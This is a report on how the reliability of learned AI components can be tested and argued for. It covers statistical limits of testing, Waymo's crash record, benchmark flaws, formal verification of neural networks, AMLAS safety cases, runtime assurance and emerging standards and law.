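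In November 2026 METR updated its chart with longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports second-hand, from The Information, that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task they can complete doubles roughly every 3.6 months. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) adds that models did worse on work that requires judgment. When METR asked the models to design new evaluations, its staff found none of the results useful.

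### From test tasks to ordinary work

Most of METR's tasks have clear instructions and a result that software can check. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, emphasises that few of them punish mistakes, as real work often does. Results from inside companies suggest that this matters. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often its agents completed real research tasks without help:

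| Human time the task would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Success also depended on the kind of work. Agents succeeded in 79 per cent of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but in only 25 per cent of those that involved writing code for running models.

Naam estimates from company data that agents succeed 80 per cent of the time on real tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. He adjusted the OpenAI figure for unclear requests and faulty tools. He calculates that projections based on METR's chart are 33 times too long for OpenAI's work and 41 times too long for Google's.

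Part of this gap comes from differences in who is timed. METR times skilled people who are new to the project, and Naam notes that a specialist who knows the work might be up to ten times faster. A job that takes an OpenAI researcher 16 minutes could therefore take METR's participants more than two and a half hours. That would still leave a threefold difference for OpenAI and a fourfold one for Google.

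## What testing can and cannot show

An agent that fails once in a hundred attempts will usually pass five runs in a row, so five successes are weak evidence that it is reliable. A longer record without failures is stronger evidence, and its strength is easy to calculate.

### The rule of three

Suppose a system fails with probability p on each trial, and the trials are independent. The chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)^n. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, set this chance to 5 per cent and solve for p:

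(1 − p)^n = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

p ≈ 3/n

If a system completes n trials without a failure, its failure rate is below 3/n with 95 per cent confidence. Statisticians call this the rule of three, and its derivation relies on ln(1 − p) being very close to −p when p is small. If an infection alert catches all of 1,000 infected patients, its miss rate is below 0.3 per cent with that confidence. The true rate may be far lower, but this test can't establish that.

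Any failure raises the limit. It is 4.7/n after one failure, 6.3/n after two and 10.5/n after five.

Real failures often come in clusters, which makes a record less informative than its length suggests. Pan and colleagues analysed 479 occasions between December 2017 and November 2019 when four companies' test cars in California left autonomous mode. The variance of Waymo's monthly counts was about twice what independent events would produce. Waymo's rate per mile seemed to fall by about 2 per cent a month, but the researchers couldn't distinguish this trend from no change once they allowed for the extra variation.

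### One failure in a billion hours

US aviation regulators aim for no more than one catastrophic error per billion flight hours, according to Rabanser and colleagues. By the rule of three, showing this by testing alone would take three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years. Testing a thousand copies at once would still take about 340 years, and nobody could change the software during that time.

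Engineers knew about this problem long before deep learning. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) considered a flight computer with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. One such computer would run for an average of 1.14 million years before failing. If 10,000 of them ran at the same time, the first failure would come after an average of 114 years.

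Butler and Finelli also examined whether testers could get around the problem by fixing each fault as it appears and extrapolating from the improvement. In one experiment, a program failed on 98 per cent of inputs after its first repair and on 0.08 per cent after its sixth. On average, each repair divided the failure rate by about four. If that trend continued, the program would reach the required rate after 23 repairs. But each remaining fault is rarer than the one before, and the 23rd alone would take an average of 340,000 years to appear.

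Separate teams can also write two versions of a program so that each can check the other. Two versions that each fail once in 100,000 hours would fail together once in 10 billion hours if their failures were independent. Butler and Finelli object that nobody can establish this independence by experiment at such low rates, because joint failures would be too rare to observe.

Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini made a similar argument in 1993. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* cites it when discussing the safety standard IEC 61508, which highly recommends statistical testing for its most demanding safety level but acknowledges that such tests can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability. In *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, Littlewood concludes that the reliability levels anyone can claim with scientific justification are "relatively modest".

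Testing can show very high reliability in a practical amount of time if a system decides rarely and runs quickly. Butler and Finelli calculate that if a system receives one input a day and a test takes a tenth of a second, testing to their aviation target would take about 16 months instead of a million years. A flight computer receives ten or more inputs a second, so testing it this way would save no time.

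### What is different about a learned model

A computer can score thousands of patients in a second, but testing an infection alert also requires the right answer for each patient. For conventional software, a specification can often supply the right answers for automatically generated inputs. No formula can determine whether an invented patient would have developed an infection, so the hospital needs real patients whose outcomes it knows. If its records included 100,000 infected patients and the alert missed none of them, the hospital could show that the miss rate was below 3 in 100,000. Faster computers would not let it show a lower rate.

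The test cases must also match how people will use the system. Reliability engineers describe this use with an operational profile, which gives the frequency of each kind of input. Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, distinguish testing that looks for faults from testing that estimates reliability. An engineer looking for faults should choose difficult inputs, but the failure rate on those inputs is not the failure rate in use. They note that most methods for testing deep networks on realistic inputs are designed to find as many errors as possible, so they can't be used to estimate reliability.

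The reliability of conventional software also depends on which inputs it receives and how often, but engineers can read its code to see which inputs it treats alike. A learned model can classify one photograph correctly and fail on an almost identical one. Dong and colleagues therefore argue that a reliability estimate for a learned model is unconvincing without evidence of how the model handles small changes to its inputs. They estimate the share of inputs close to a test case that the model gets wrong, and combine this with how often inputs of that kind occur. They prefer a share to a guarantee that no nearby error exists, because people accept some risk in every practical application and such guarantees are rarely achievable.

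### How many miles a driverless car needs

Driving has a less demanding benchmark than aviation, because people already do it and often crash. In 2013, US roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, a report from the research organisation RAND, calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel to match that rate with confidence C:

miles without a death = ln(1 − C) / ln(1 − death rate per mile)

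"Driving to Safety", a 2016 RAND report, calculates that self-driving cars would have to travel 275 million miles without a fatality to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that their fatality rate is no higher than that of human drivers in the United States. The calculation applies the rule of three to driving. A hundred cars travelling day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance. When the report appeared, Google's test cars had driven about 1.3 million miles.

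That distance is enough only if nobody dies. A single death would raise it to about 435 million miles. Estimating the death rate to within 20 per cent would take about 96 deaths, which at the human rate would mean driving 8.8 billion miles. If a fleet's true death rate were 20 per cent below the human one, it would take roughly 5 billion miles to show a statistically significant difference with Kalra and Paddock's test.

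Injuries are much more common than deaths, at 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, so about 4 million miles without one would be enough to show that a self-driving fleet matches the human rate. Testing can therefore provide strong evidence about injuries long before it provides any useful evidence about deaths.

### Waymo's crash record

Waymo, a sister company of Google that runs driverless taxis, publishes the largest set of results. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. The table shows crashes per million miles, whoever was at fault:

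| Crash outcome | Waymo | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
| Airbag opened in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |

The Waymo figures come from crash reports that federal rules require, and the human figures come from police records for ordinary streets in the same areas. Waymo adjusts the benchmark to reflect the parts of each city where its cars drive most. It also raises the human rate for crashes with any injury, because people don't report about a third of them to the police. It doesn't raise the human rates for the other two outcomes, which probably makes human drivers look slightly safer than they are.

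Chance can't explain the gap in serious crashes. The percentages imply that Waymo had about 3, where the benchmark predicts 58, and a 95 per cent confidence interval around 3 extends only to about 9. Biased data is a more plausible source of error. For example, Waymo counts a crash as serious only if a police report confirms it, and marks the severity as unknown if it can't get the report in time.

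The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body funded by insurers, made its own comparison in *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). Its researchers removed duplicates from the federal crash reports for 2021 to 2024 and judged which crashes an ordinary driver would have reported to the police. Over about 50 million driverless miles, Waymo had 68 per cent fewer of these crashes than human drivers and 81 per cent fewer injury crashes. Waymo's own figure for injury crashes is almost the same. Results varied by city, from 76 per cent fewer police-reportable crashes in Phoenix to 4 per cent more in Austin, where the sample was small.

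Waymo supplied the mileage, so the check is not completely independent. Other companies don't publish their mileage, so outsiders can't calculate their crash rates. The institute's president, David Harkey, said the federal reporting system isn't good enough to monitor a large expansion.

### What the critics dispute

Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) reports an objection to comparing Waymo's cars with the average human-driven vehicle. Waymo's cars have expensive sensors and automatic braking, while the average vehicle may be old and its driver distracted. The comparison might therefore show the benefits of emergency braking more than those of the driving software.

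Waymo's results by type of crash are evidence against this explanation. Emergency braking mainly prevents a car from running into the one ahead, yet Waymo had 96 per cent fewer injury crashes between vehicles at intersections and only 48 per cent fewer front-to-rear injury crashes. Waymo also cites a study it carried out with the insurer Swiss Re, in which its cars had 90 per cent fewer injury claims over 25 million miles than human-driven cars from the 2018 to 2021 model years. A comparison with sober, attentive drivers would be harder, because nobody records how many miles such people drive.

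Infobae also reports criticism from Phil Koopman, a safety specialist at Carnegie Mellon University, who argues that overall figures can serve as publicity and play down unusual failures, traffic jams and minor incidents. In 2025, for example, Waymo recalled its software because its cars could drive past stopped school buses. Most such violations injure nobody, so such a fault can persist while the injury rate remains low.

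Raw counts can also make the record look worse than it is. Infobae notes that Waymo reported 797 crashes to the federal government in six months, but the reporting rules covered any physical contact. Waymo estimates that in 41 per cent of its reported collisions with vehicles or objects, neither vehicle's speed changed by as much as one mile per hour.

The mileage supports the claim that Waymo's cars have had far fewer injury crashes per mile than average human drivers on ordinary streets in these cities. It doesn't yet support a similar claim about deaths. Waymo says it has too few miles to compare death rates, and it doesn't list fatal crashes separately. Its total is slightly below the 275 million miles in Kalra and Paddock's calculation, which assumes no deaths. The results also exclude freeways and include almost no driving in snow. Analysts quoted by Quartz (2026) say the cars travel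 only on city roads that Waymo has mapped in advance.

The record also falls far short of the aviation target. At an average of 25 miles per hour, 271 million miles is about 11 million hours. Even with no failures, that would only show a failure rate below about one in 3.6 million hours, a limit nearly 300 times the target rate.

### Evidence about software that has changed

Waymo's total combines many versions of its software, and results for one version may not hold for the next, because models from the same training procedure can behave differently even when their test scores agree. Retraining can alter any parameter of a network, and nobody can reliably predict the effects, whereas an engineer who changes one line of a conventional program can often work out which functions it affects.

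Starting the count again with each version would leave too little evidence about rare events. Waymo added about 50 million miles between March and June 2026. If it had released new software every month, each version would have driven about 17 million miles:

| Outcome | Crashes or deaths expected at the human rate in 17 million miles |
|---|---|
| Any injury | 64 |
| Serious injury or death | 3.6 |
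| Death, at the 2013 national rate | 0.2 |

A month would be long enough to show that a new version causes fewer injury crashes than human drivers do. A month without a serious crash would be just enough evidence that it also causes fewer of those, but a month without a death would be almost no evidence that it causes fewer deaths.

Waymo defends combining results from different software versions by noting that researchers evaluated earlier safety technologies, such as automatic braking, by grouping several manufacturers' systems. Newer versions also account for most of its miles. Steady results over many releases are evidence that the company's process for developing and checking software works, which gives some reason to trust the next release. But they can't rule out a serious fault that the latest retraining introduced.

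### When the test itself is wrong

A test set held back from the training records has the same shortcuts, gaps and mistaken labels as those records, however large it is. Thomas Dietterich, who served on the National Academies committee, says in Frueh (2025), *Making Machine Learning Safer in High-Stakes Settings*, that such records are often a by-product of ordinary business, collected without regard to where the system will operate. He recommends collecting data specifically to cover the conditions of use, including different weather and lighting.

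Leakage occurs when information from the test set gets into training. Suppose a hospital has 20 readings from each of 500 patients and chooses a tenth of the readings at random as its test set. Almost every patient in the test set will also have readings in the training set. A flexible model could learn to identify individual patients and match them to their recorded outcomes, which would be useless for new patients. The hospital can prevent this by putting all of each patient's readings in the same set.

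Language models are especially prone to leakage because they train on so much public text. If a model has memorised 200 of a benchmark's 1,000 questions and can answer half of the others, it scores 60 per cent instead of 50. Developers can search the training text for exact copies of the questions, but translations and reworded versions are harder to find.

Answer keys can also be wrong. Rabanser and colleagues left out 24 of the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench because of errors. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems taken from real software projects. OpenAI examined 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4 per cent of them (about 82 problems, or 16 per cent of the benchmark) had tests that reject some correct solutions. It also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training. Faulty tests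 lower a capable model's score and leaked problems raise it, so it is impossible to tell from the score alone whether it is too high or too low.

Errors in the answer key also limit how much reliability a test can demonstrate. Suppose an infection alert is wrong about 1 patient in 1,000, but doctors recorded the wrong outcome for 1 in 100. The test will show the alert making about 11 errors per 1,000 patients, when 10 of them are the doctors' errors. To confirm the alert's error rate, the hospital would have to investigate every case where the alert and the doctors disagree, and some where they agree.

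### Scenarios and simulation

Because road mileage accumulates slowly, Kalra and Paddock called for other ways to demonstrate safety. Their suggestions include simulators, accelerated tests, scenario tests and pilot studies, according to the engineering site GlobalSpec.

A scenario test focuses on one situation, such as a child running out from behind a parked van. Suppose a car meets this situation once every 100,000 miles. To show by ordinary driving that the car hits the child less than once in 1,000 encounters, engineers would need 3,000 encounters without a collision, which would take 300 million miles. A simulator can run 3,000 variations in a short time, changing the child's speed, the light and the position of the van.

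To turn such results into an overall crash rate, engineers combine them with how often each situation occurs:

crashes per mile = sum over scenarios of (encounters per mile × chance of a crash per encounter)

If the chance of a crash in this scenario is 1 in 1,000, the scenario contributes one crash per 100 million miles. This estimate is only as accurate as the simulator and the figure for how often children run out. It also omits any situation the engineers didn't list. If one mile in a million contains such a situation and the car crashes in a tenth of them, these situations add ten crashes per 100 million miles, ten times as many as the tested scenario.

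Recorded accidents are one source of realistic scenarios. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and simulated them with its software replacing each driver in turn. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the dangerous situation, and 82 per cent of crashes when it replaced the other driver. This is useful evidence about the mistakes that people make, but it can't reveal crashes that only the software would cause, because the records cover only human drivers.

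### Stress tests

Pan and colleagues describe three kinds of stress test that make weaknesses appear sooner. Engineers can give the system many more tasks than usual, feed it damaged or misleading inputs, or worsen the conditions it operates in, for example with bad weather or failing tools.

Manufacturers have long tested physical products under unusually harsh conditions. They may run an electronic component at a high temperature and use a known relationship between heat and wear to estimate its lifetime in normal use. There is no comparably general law for learned models. If a vision system misses 20 per cent of pedestrians in dense simulated fog, nobody can calculate from that figure how many it will miss on a clear day.

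Stress tests are better for showing how a system fails and whether its safeguards work. For an agent, Pan and colleagues recommend corrupting its memory, planting misleading content and offering it tools it isn't permitted to use. They also cite experiments that disrupted an agent's connections to other services. In those experiments, reliability depended on the surrounding software as well as the model. A hospital could delete the lactate readings from a set of test records and check that the alert requests a new measurement instead of returning a low score. The test would take an afternoon, but it wouldn't show how often readings go missing, which the hospital would need to learn from its laboratory's records.

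## Building a safety argument around a learned component

Engineers usually show that a dangerous machine is safe by arguing from its design as well as from test results. They know what each part should do, why it does it and what happens if it fails. The design argument is harder to make for a learned component, because nobody designed the rule it follows.

### The V-model

Safety engineers often draw the development of a system as a V. The left arm goes down from the hazards to the requirements for the whole system, then to the requirements for each component. The code is at the bottom. The right arm goes up through tests of each component, of the assembled system, and of the system in its real setting. Every level on the left has a matching test on the right.

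The hospital's old temperature alarm fits this scheme. The hazard is that staff overlook a fever, and the requirement is that the alarm sounds above 38.5 °C. One line of code compares the temperature with that limit, and tests at 38.4 and 38.6 °C check it. An engineer can trace the requirement to the code and tests, or trace the code back to the reason it is there.

A camera system that must recognise stop signs breaks this chain. A collection of labelled images takes the place of a more detailed specification. No particular parameter carries out the requirement, so nobody can trace it to a place in the model. A common measure of test completeness, how much of the code the tests have run, also stops being useful. It works for conventional safety-critical software, but a typical image network performs the same operations on every picture, so a single photograph can run all of its code.

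The National Academies would keep the V-model but change the work at each level. Engineers would first divide the operational domain (the conditions under which the system is meant to work) into scenarios, such as turning right across a pedestrian crossing. For each scenario, they would specify how much training data to collect and how it must vary. They would train the system to make fewer errors in the scenarios where mistakes do the most harm, rather than to minimize its average error.

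Engineers can estimate how much data they need by plotting a component's error against the size of its training set. Suppose a detector misses 8 per cent of signs after training on 10,000 images and 4 per cent after 40,000. If each fourfold increase keeps halving the error, a 1 per cent miss rate needs 640,000 images and a 0.1 per cent rate needs 64 million. The designers may then prefer to accept 1 per cent and spend the money on a map of known stop signs.

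The committee also wants a separate team to write its own data requirements and collect its own test data. If several teams independently arrive at similar requirements, that is some evidence that they are right. Machine learning specialists and software engineers also need to take care with vocabulary when they work together. *Assuring the Machine Learning Lifecycle* (Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson, 2019) points out that "validation" in machine learning means checking a model repeatedly during training to tune it, while in software engineering it means an independent assessment of whether the finished system meets its users' needs.

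### Proving something about a network

Formal verification uses mathematics to show that a property holds for every input in some range, including inputs that nobody has tested. The small temperature network from the discussion of training shows how this works:

h₁ = max(0, T − 38)

h₂ = max(0, 36 − T)

z = 2h₁ + 2h₂ − 1

Suppose the hospital wants proof that the risk stays below 80 per cent for every temperature from 35 to 39 °C. This requires z to stay below 1.39. Over that range, h₁ and h₂ each lie between 0 and 1. Taking both at their maximum gives an upper limit of 2 + 2 − 1 = 3 for z, which is too high to prove the property.

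The limit is too high because it allows for a patient who is too hot and too cold at once. Splitting the range at 37 °C removes this mistake. From 35 to 37 °C, h₁ is always 0, and from 37 to 39 °C, h₂ is always 0, so z is at most 1 in both halves. The risk therefore never exceeds 73 per cent in this range, and the property holds for all of the infinitely many temperatures in it.

This method is called branch and bound. A program calculates a rough limit and, if it isn't good enough, splits the problem into smaller cases and tries again. There can be too many cases to check one by one. Each unit of this kind can be either zero or positive, so a network with 300 units has up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations, a number with 91 digits. Good limits rule out most combinations without examining them, but the computing time can still grow exponentially.

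Researchers have long tested such programs on ACAS Xu, a set of 45 networks that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Each has 300 units and five inputs that describe the positions and movements of two aircraft. With so few inputs, engineers can write useful properties directly as formulas, for instance that a network must never advise a turn towards a nearby aircraft. Nobody can write a similar formula for "there is a stop sign in this picture". For images, researchers usually settle for a guarantee that small pixel changes don't alter the answer, which is what certified defences provide.

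### What the 2026 competition showed

An annual competition tests verification programs on a shared set of problems. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports the latest results. Each problem consists of a network, a property and a time limit, and a program can solve it by proving the property or by finding an input that violates it.

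The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 94 per cent of the main track's 3,373 problems, proving the property in 1,982 and finding a violation in 1,182. The competitors propose many of the problems and vote on which belong in the main track, so this result doesn't mean that researchers can verify 94 per cent of networks. A deliberately simple program, which searches for a violation and then tries to prove the property without splitting, solved 46 per cent.

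The size of a network is also a poor guide to how hard it is to verify, because much depends on how many of its inputs can vary:

| What the network does | Parameters | Inputs that can vary |
|---|---|---|
| Checks the safety of simple control systems | 1,000–4,000 | 2–6 |
| Advises aircraft (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 5 |
| Classifies small pictures with a transformer | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 |
| Classifies small pictures in the TinyImageNet set | 3.6 million | 9,408 |
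| Generates pictures of a vehicle on the road | 500,000–68 million | 5 |

The road-picture networks can be large, but only five numbers vary. Thousands of inputs can change in the image classifiers, whose pictures are much smaller than those from a car's camera. In 2025 a National Academies committee judged, based on the 2023 competition, that verification was orders of magnitude behind the best perception models. The 2026 networks don't change that judgement much. The committee considers it infeasible to extend existing methods to give meaningful safety guarantees for large language models.

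More teams now take part. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) lists seven programs, compared with 13 in 2026. But the problems change from year to year, so the scores don't show how fast the methods are improving. Ladner and colleagues suggest adding a fixed set of problems to measure this.

Networks trained to be easy to verify give a better idea of what a guarantee costs. Ladner and colleagues report results for six such networks, each tested on 10,000 images with up to 1,000 seconds per image. The table shows four of them. "Proven accuracy" is the share of images that the network classifies correctly and for which the program proved that no permitted change alters the answer:

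| Images | Largest change per pixel value | Network | Ordinary accuracy | Proven accuracy | Ran out of time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | Standard | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | Wide | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | Standard | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| TinyImageNet | 1/255 | Standard | 41.2% | 27.8% | 2.4% |

A change of 8/255 is about 3 per cent of the brightness range. A network made to tolerate a change of that size is wrong about more than two ordinary pictures in five. For the smaller change, the wide network has a lower proven accuracy than the standard one, but it may not be less robust, because the program ran out of time on it more often. If every unfinished case turned out well, the wide network would reach 74.6 per cent and the standard network 72.6 per cent.

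### Proofs about the wrong thing

A correct proof can cover changes that hardly matter in practice. Some competition problems replace pixel changes with movements of an indoor robot's camera, which are closer to what a real robot encounters. But these movements are tiny, such as a hundredth of a millimetre forwards or a 4,000th of a degree of rotation.

A proof can also cover only part of a system. In one set of problems about language, researchers reworded sentences without changing their meaning and used a language model to turn each version into a list of 30 numbers. They then drew a box around the numbers for all the versions of a sentence and asked for proof that a small classifier, such as one that recognises when a user asks whether a chatbot is human, gives the same answer everywhere in the box. The proof covers the classifier but not the language model that produced the numbers,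 and a new wording could fall outside the box.

Verification programs also make mistakes. The competition's organisers counted one wrong or unsupported answer from α,β-CROWN, 94 from NeuralSAT, which came fourth, and 955 from another program, whose developer blamed a late bug in how it reported violations. To catch programs that wrongly claim a proof, the organisers include one set of problems whose answers they already know and another with violations that ordinary searches tend to miss.

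Many proofs also treat numbers as exact, but the computer that runs the network rounds them. An input very close to a boundary can therefore satisfy a property on one machine and violate it on another.

The program in second place, Vibecheck, scored 2,279 points to the winner's 2,344, and the competition counted no wrong answers against it. Its developers wrote it over two months with Claude Code, an AI programming tool. An engineer might hesitate to base a safety claim on a proof from AI-written software. The software's origin would matter less if Vibecheck also produced a record of each proof that a much simpler program could check. The organisers hope to require such records eventually.

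### Following one claim about a stop sign

Neither tests nor proofs are enough alone, so engineers combine them in a safety case. The best-developed method for learned components is AMLAS, from the University of York. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) explains it with the example of a car that must stop at stop signs. The numbers are illustrative, but it shows how a single claim passes through all six stages of AMLAS.

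In the first stage, engineers derive the detector's requirements from what the car must do to be safe. Missing a stop sign could cause a collision, so they ask how many missed signs per 1,000 miles would be acceptable, perhaps by comparison with a careful driver. They also work out how far away the car must recognise the sign to stop comfortably. They then require the detector to find any stop sign on the car's path in 95 per cent of the video frames in which the sign is within 80 metres. Other requirements limit false detections and errors in the sign's position.

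The second stage turns this into something engineers can measure on a model. Paterson and colleagues use mean average precision, a score between 0 and 1 that combines missed signs, false detections and position errors. They require the detector to score at least 0.90 across set ranges of rain, fog, glare, light, damage and obstruction.

The third stage specifies the data. The training images must include every realistic combination of those conditions, and the listed levels give up to 1,728 combinations (4 × 4 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 3). In the example, the images come from Germany but the car will drive in Britain, so the developers remove signs that British roads don't have. They also add synthetic images of heavy rain because the dataset has too few.

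In the fourth stage, the developers train many candidate models and choose one with a good balance between missed signs and false detections. They record the reasons for each decision. In the fifth stage, a separate team tests the chosen model on data the developers never used, with extra examples of difficult conditions such as fog combined with low light. The team also looks for the fog density at which the score drops below 0.90 and compares it with the densities the car is likely to encounter.

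In the last stage, engineers put the model into the car. The car's computer may store the parameters with fewer digits, which can reduce accuracy, so the engineers repeat the tests on that computer. They also plan how to monitor the detector in use and what the car should do if the detector's performance falls.

The safety case connects these steps in a diagram. The main claim is at the top, with the smaller claims that support it below and the evidence at the bottom. The diagram shows the context and assumptions for each claim, so a reviewer who doubts that synthetic rain resembles real rain can see which claims depend on that assumption.

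### Where the stop-sign argument could fail

A reviewer could start with the 95 per cent figure. At 30 miles per hour, a car takes about six seconds to cover 80 metres, and a camera taking 30 pictures a second records about 180 frames. If the detector misses nine frames scattered among them, the car will still stop. But a detector that misses one sign in 20 completely, and detects the others in every frame, also succeeds in 95 per cent of frames overall, and the car will drive past the missed sign. The requirement therefore has to apply to each sign separately, or the engineers need evidence that the misses are scattered.

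The combined score has a similar weakness, because fewer false detections can make up for more missed signs. Paterson and colleagues accept that developers must show that a score of 0.90 satisfies all the original requirements. Their open questions include how to choose precise measures, how to justify the data requirements, and how to check that the evidence stays valid during use.

The whole argument also depends on the description of the operating environment. AMLAS makes assumptions visible but can't supply missing ones. If nobody thought of snow covering the sign, there will be no requirement, data or test for it, and the diagram will still look complete.

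Researchers have applied the method to emergency braking for pedestrians, a wildfire alert that one of the method's developers worked on, and a system that recommends treatment for sepsis. For the sepsis system, one of the hardest parts was deciding which treatments would be unsafe, which doctors, developers and safety engineers had to do together. A system that helps diagnose prostate cancer produced a hazard its designers had not foreseen. It could correctly identify a sample as cancerous but mark too little of the affected tissue, so the team reopened its original hazard analysis.

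These cases show that people can use the method, but they don't show that it prevents accidents. Paterson and colleagues are still evaluating it, and describe independent applications, such as its use for emergency braking, as evidence of both its benefits and its limitations. They designed it mainly for models trained on labelled examples, and it does not yet cover large language models.

### A simpler controller in reserve

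Engineers use runtime assurance to keep a machine safe even though its learned component will sometimes be wrong. A learned controller operates the machine as long as the machine is well inside a safe region. A simple program monitors the machine and, near the edge of that region, hands control to a backup that engineers have verified by conventional means. The safety argument therefore doesn't depend on the learned controller being right.

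Suppose a car is travelling at 20 metres per second towards a stationary obstacle. The backup brakes at 5 metres per second squared after a delay of half a second, and the monitor checks the distance ten times a second. In the tenth of a second before the next check, the learned controller could do the worst possible thing and accelerate at 2 metres per second squared. The car would travel 2 metres and reach 20.2 metres per second. The backup must therefore take over while the obstacle is still at least this far away:

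2 + 20.2 × 0.5 + 20.2² / (2 × 5) ≈ 53 metres

If the monitor works, the car stops in time whatever the learned controller does. An engineer can check each of the four or five numbers in the calculation without understanding the network.

The guarantee holds only if those numbers are right. On a wet road that allows braking at 3 metres per second squared, the car needs 80 metres to stop, so a monitor set for a dry road will act too late. If the distance reading can be up to 10 per cent too high, the limit has to rise from 53 to about 58 metres. If the car relies on a learned vision system to find obstacles and that system misses this one, the monitor receives no distance and the backup never starts. Radar can help if it doesn't tend to fail in the same situations as the camera.

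The National Academies describe the same problem for software that decides whether a car is inside its operational domain. If a car may drive itself only on freeways, by day and in good weather, satellite positioning can identify the road, but recognising fog may take a learned component that makes errors of its own. Engineers would train it on examples from all around the edge of the domain, and set it to catch nearly every departure without too many false alarms. This assumes that the examples cover all the ways of leaving the domain, which engineers can't confirm before the system goes into use. Novelty detectors depend on a similar assumption.

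A large safety margin also makes the car brake more often when it doesn't need to, and unexpected braking can cause a collision from behind. A car can usually stop, but some systems have no such simple safe state. An aircraft can't stop in flight, and an infection alert that switches itself off leaves patients unwatched. If a lactate reading is missing, the hospital's software could fall back on the old 38.5-degree rule and ask a nurse to take a new measurement, but that rule misses infections without a fever.

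For controllers with only a few inputs, verification programs can help establish the safe region itself. In one set of problems in the 2026 competition, networks with two to six inputs marked out such a region for simple control tasks. The programs had to check, for every possible state, that the region contains no dangerous states and that the machine can't drift out of it.

The idea also applies to agents that act through software. If an agent's task is to tidy one shared folder, an ordinary program can block every command that deletes a file or touches another folder. This check doesn't depend on how the language model chose the command. It works for rules that a programmer can write as code, such as "never delete", but not for "never delete anything important".

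### Standards and law

Official documents increasingly recognise learned components, but many give guidance instead of firm requirements. ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report published in 2024, describes the properties and difficulties relevant to using AI in safety functions. According to the National Academies, a follow-up, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is meant to set requirements and validation methods, and could influence the standards for cars, industrial machinery and process plants. It was still a draft when the National Academies committee reported in 2025.

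In December 2024, ISO published ISO/PAS 8800, which deals specifically with AI in road vehicles. A PAS, or publicly available specification, is a document that ISO issues to meet an urgent need before there is agreement on a full standard. ISO/PAS 8800 supplements ISO 26262, the standard that assumes a complete specification. Paterson and colleagues say that AMLAS has supported this work.

Aviation regulators are addressing AI in stages. In a 2024 concept paper, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) turns the V into a W by adding a loop for managing data, training the model and checking the training before engineers put the model into the aircraft. In November 2025, EASA opened a consultation on its first regulatory proposal for AI. In a 2024 roadmap, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) distinguishes "learned" AI, whose parameters stay fixed in use, from "learning" AI,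 which continues to change. Fixed models fit existing certification better because the aircraft flies with the same model that engineers tested. The standards bodies SAE and EUROCAE began work in 2019 on a joint standard for machine learning in aircraft, numbered ARP6983 and ED-324.

The National Academies note that the FAA usually gets involved early in the development of an aircraft system, while the US road safety regulator more often gets involved near the end. This timing matters for a learned component because an inspector who arrives at the end can test the model but can't easily change what data the developers collected.

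Article 15 of the EU's AI Act legally requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently throughout their lifetime. Developers must state the system's accuracy in its instructions. The article mentions backup plans as a way to achieve robustness. It also requires measures against feedback loops in systems that continue to learn, and against inputs altered to mislead a model. It sets no numerical thresholds, so what it requires in practice will depend on technical standards that European bodies have been asked to write.

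The duty does not apply yet. The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) that an amending law took effect on 27 July 2026 and moved the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The first date, originally August 2026, is for uses that the Act lists directly, such as recruitment. The second, originally August 2027, is for AI in products that existing EU safety laws cover. For cars and aircraft, the Act mostly leaves the details to each sector's rules.

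### A new discipline or an old one

The National Academies conclude that putting learned components safely into physical systems "requires a new engineering discipline". Machine learning researchers would have to consider whole systems, not just models, and safety engineers would have to accept components that are specified with data and regularly make errors. The committee finds both fields lacking because most machine learning research assumes that the data already exist and that their distribution will not change, while safety engineering tries to remove uncertainty that a learned component can't avoid.

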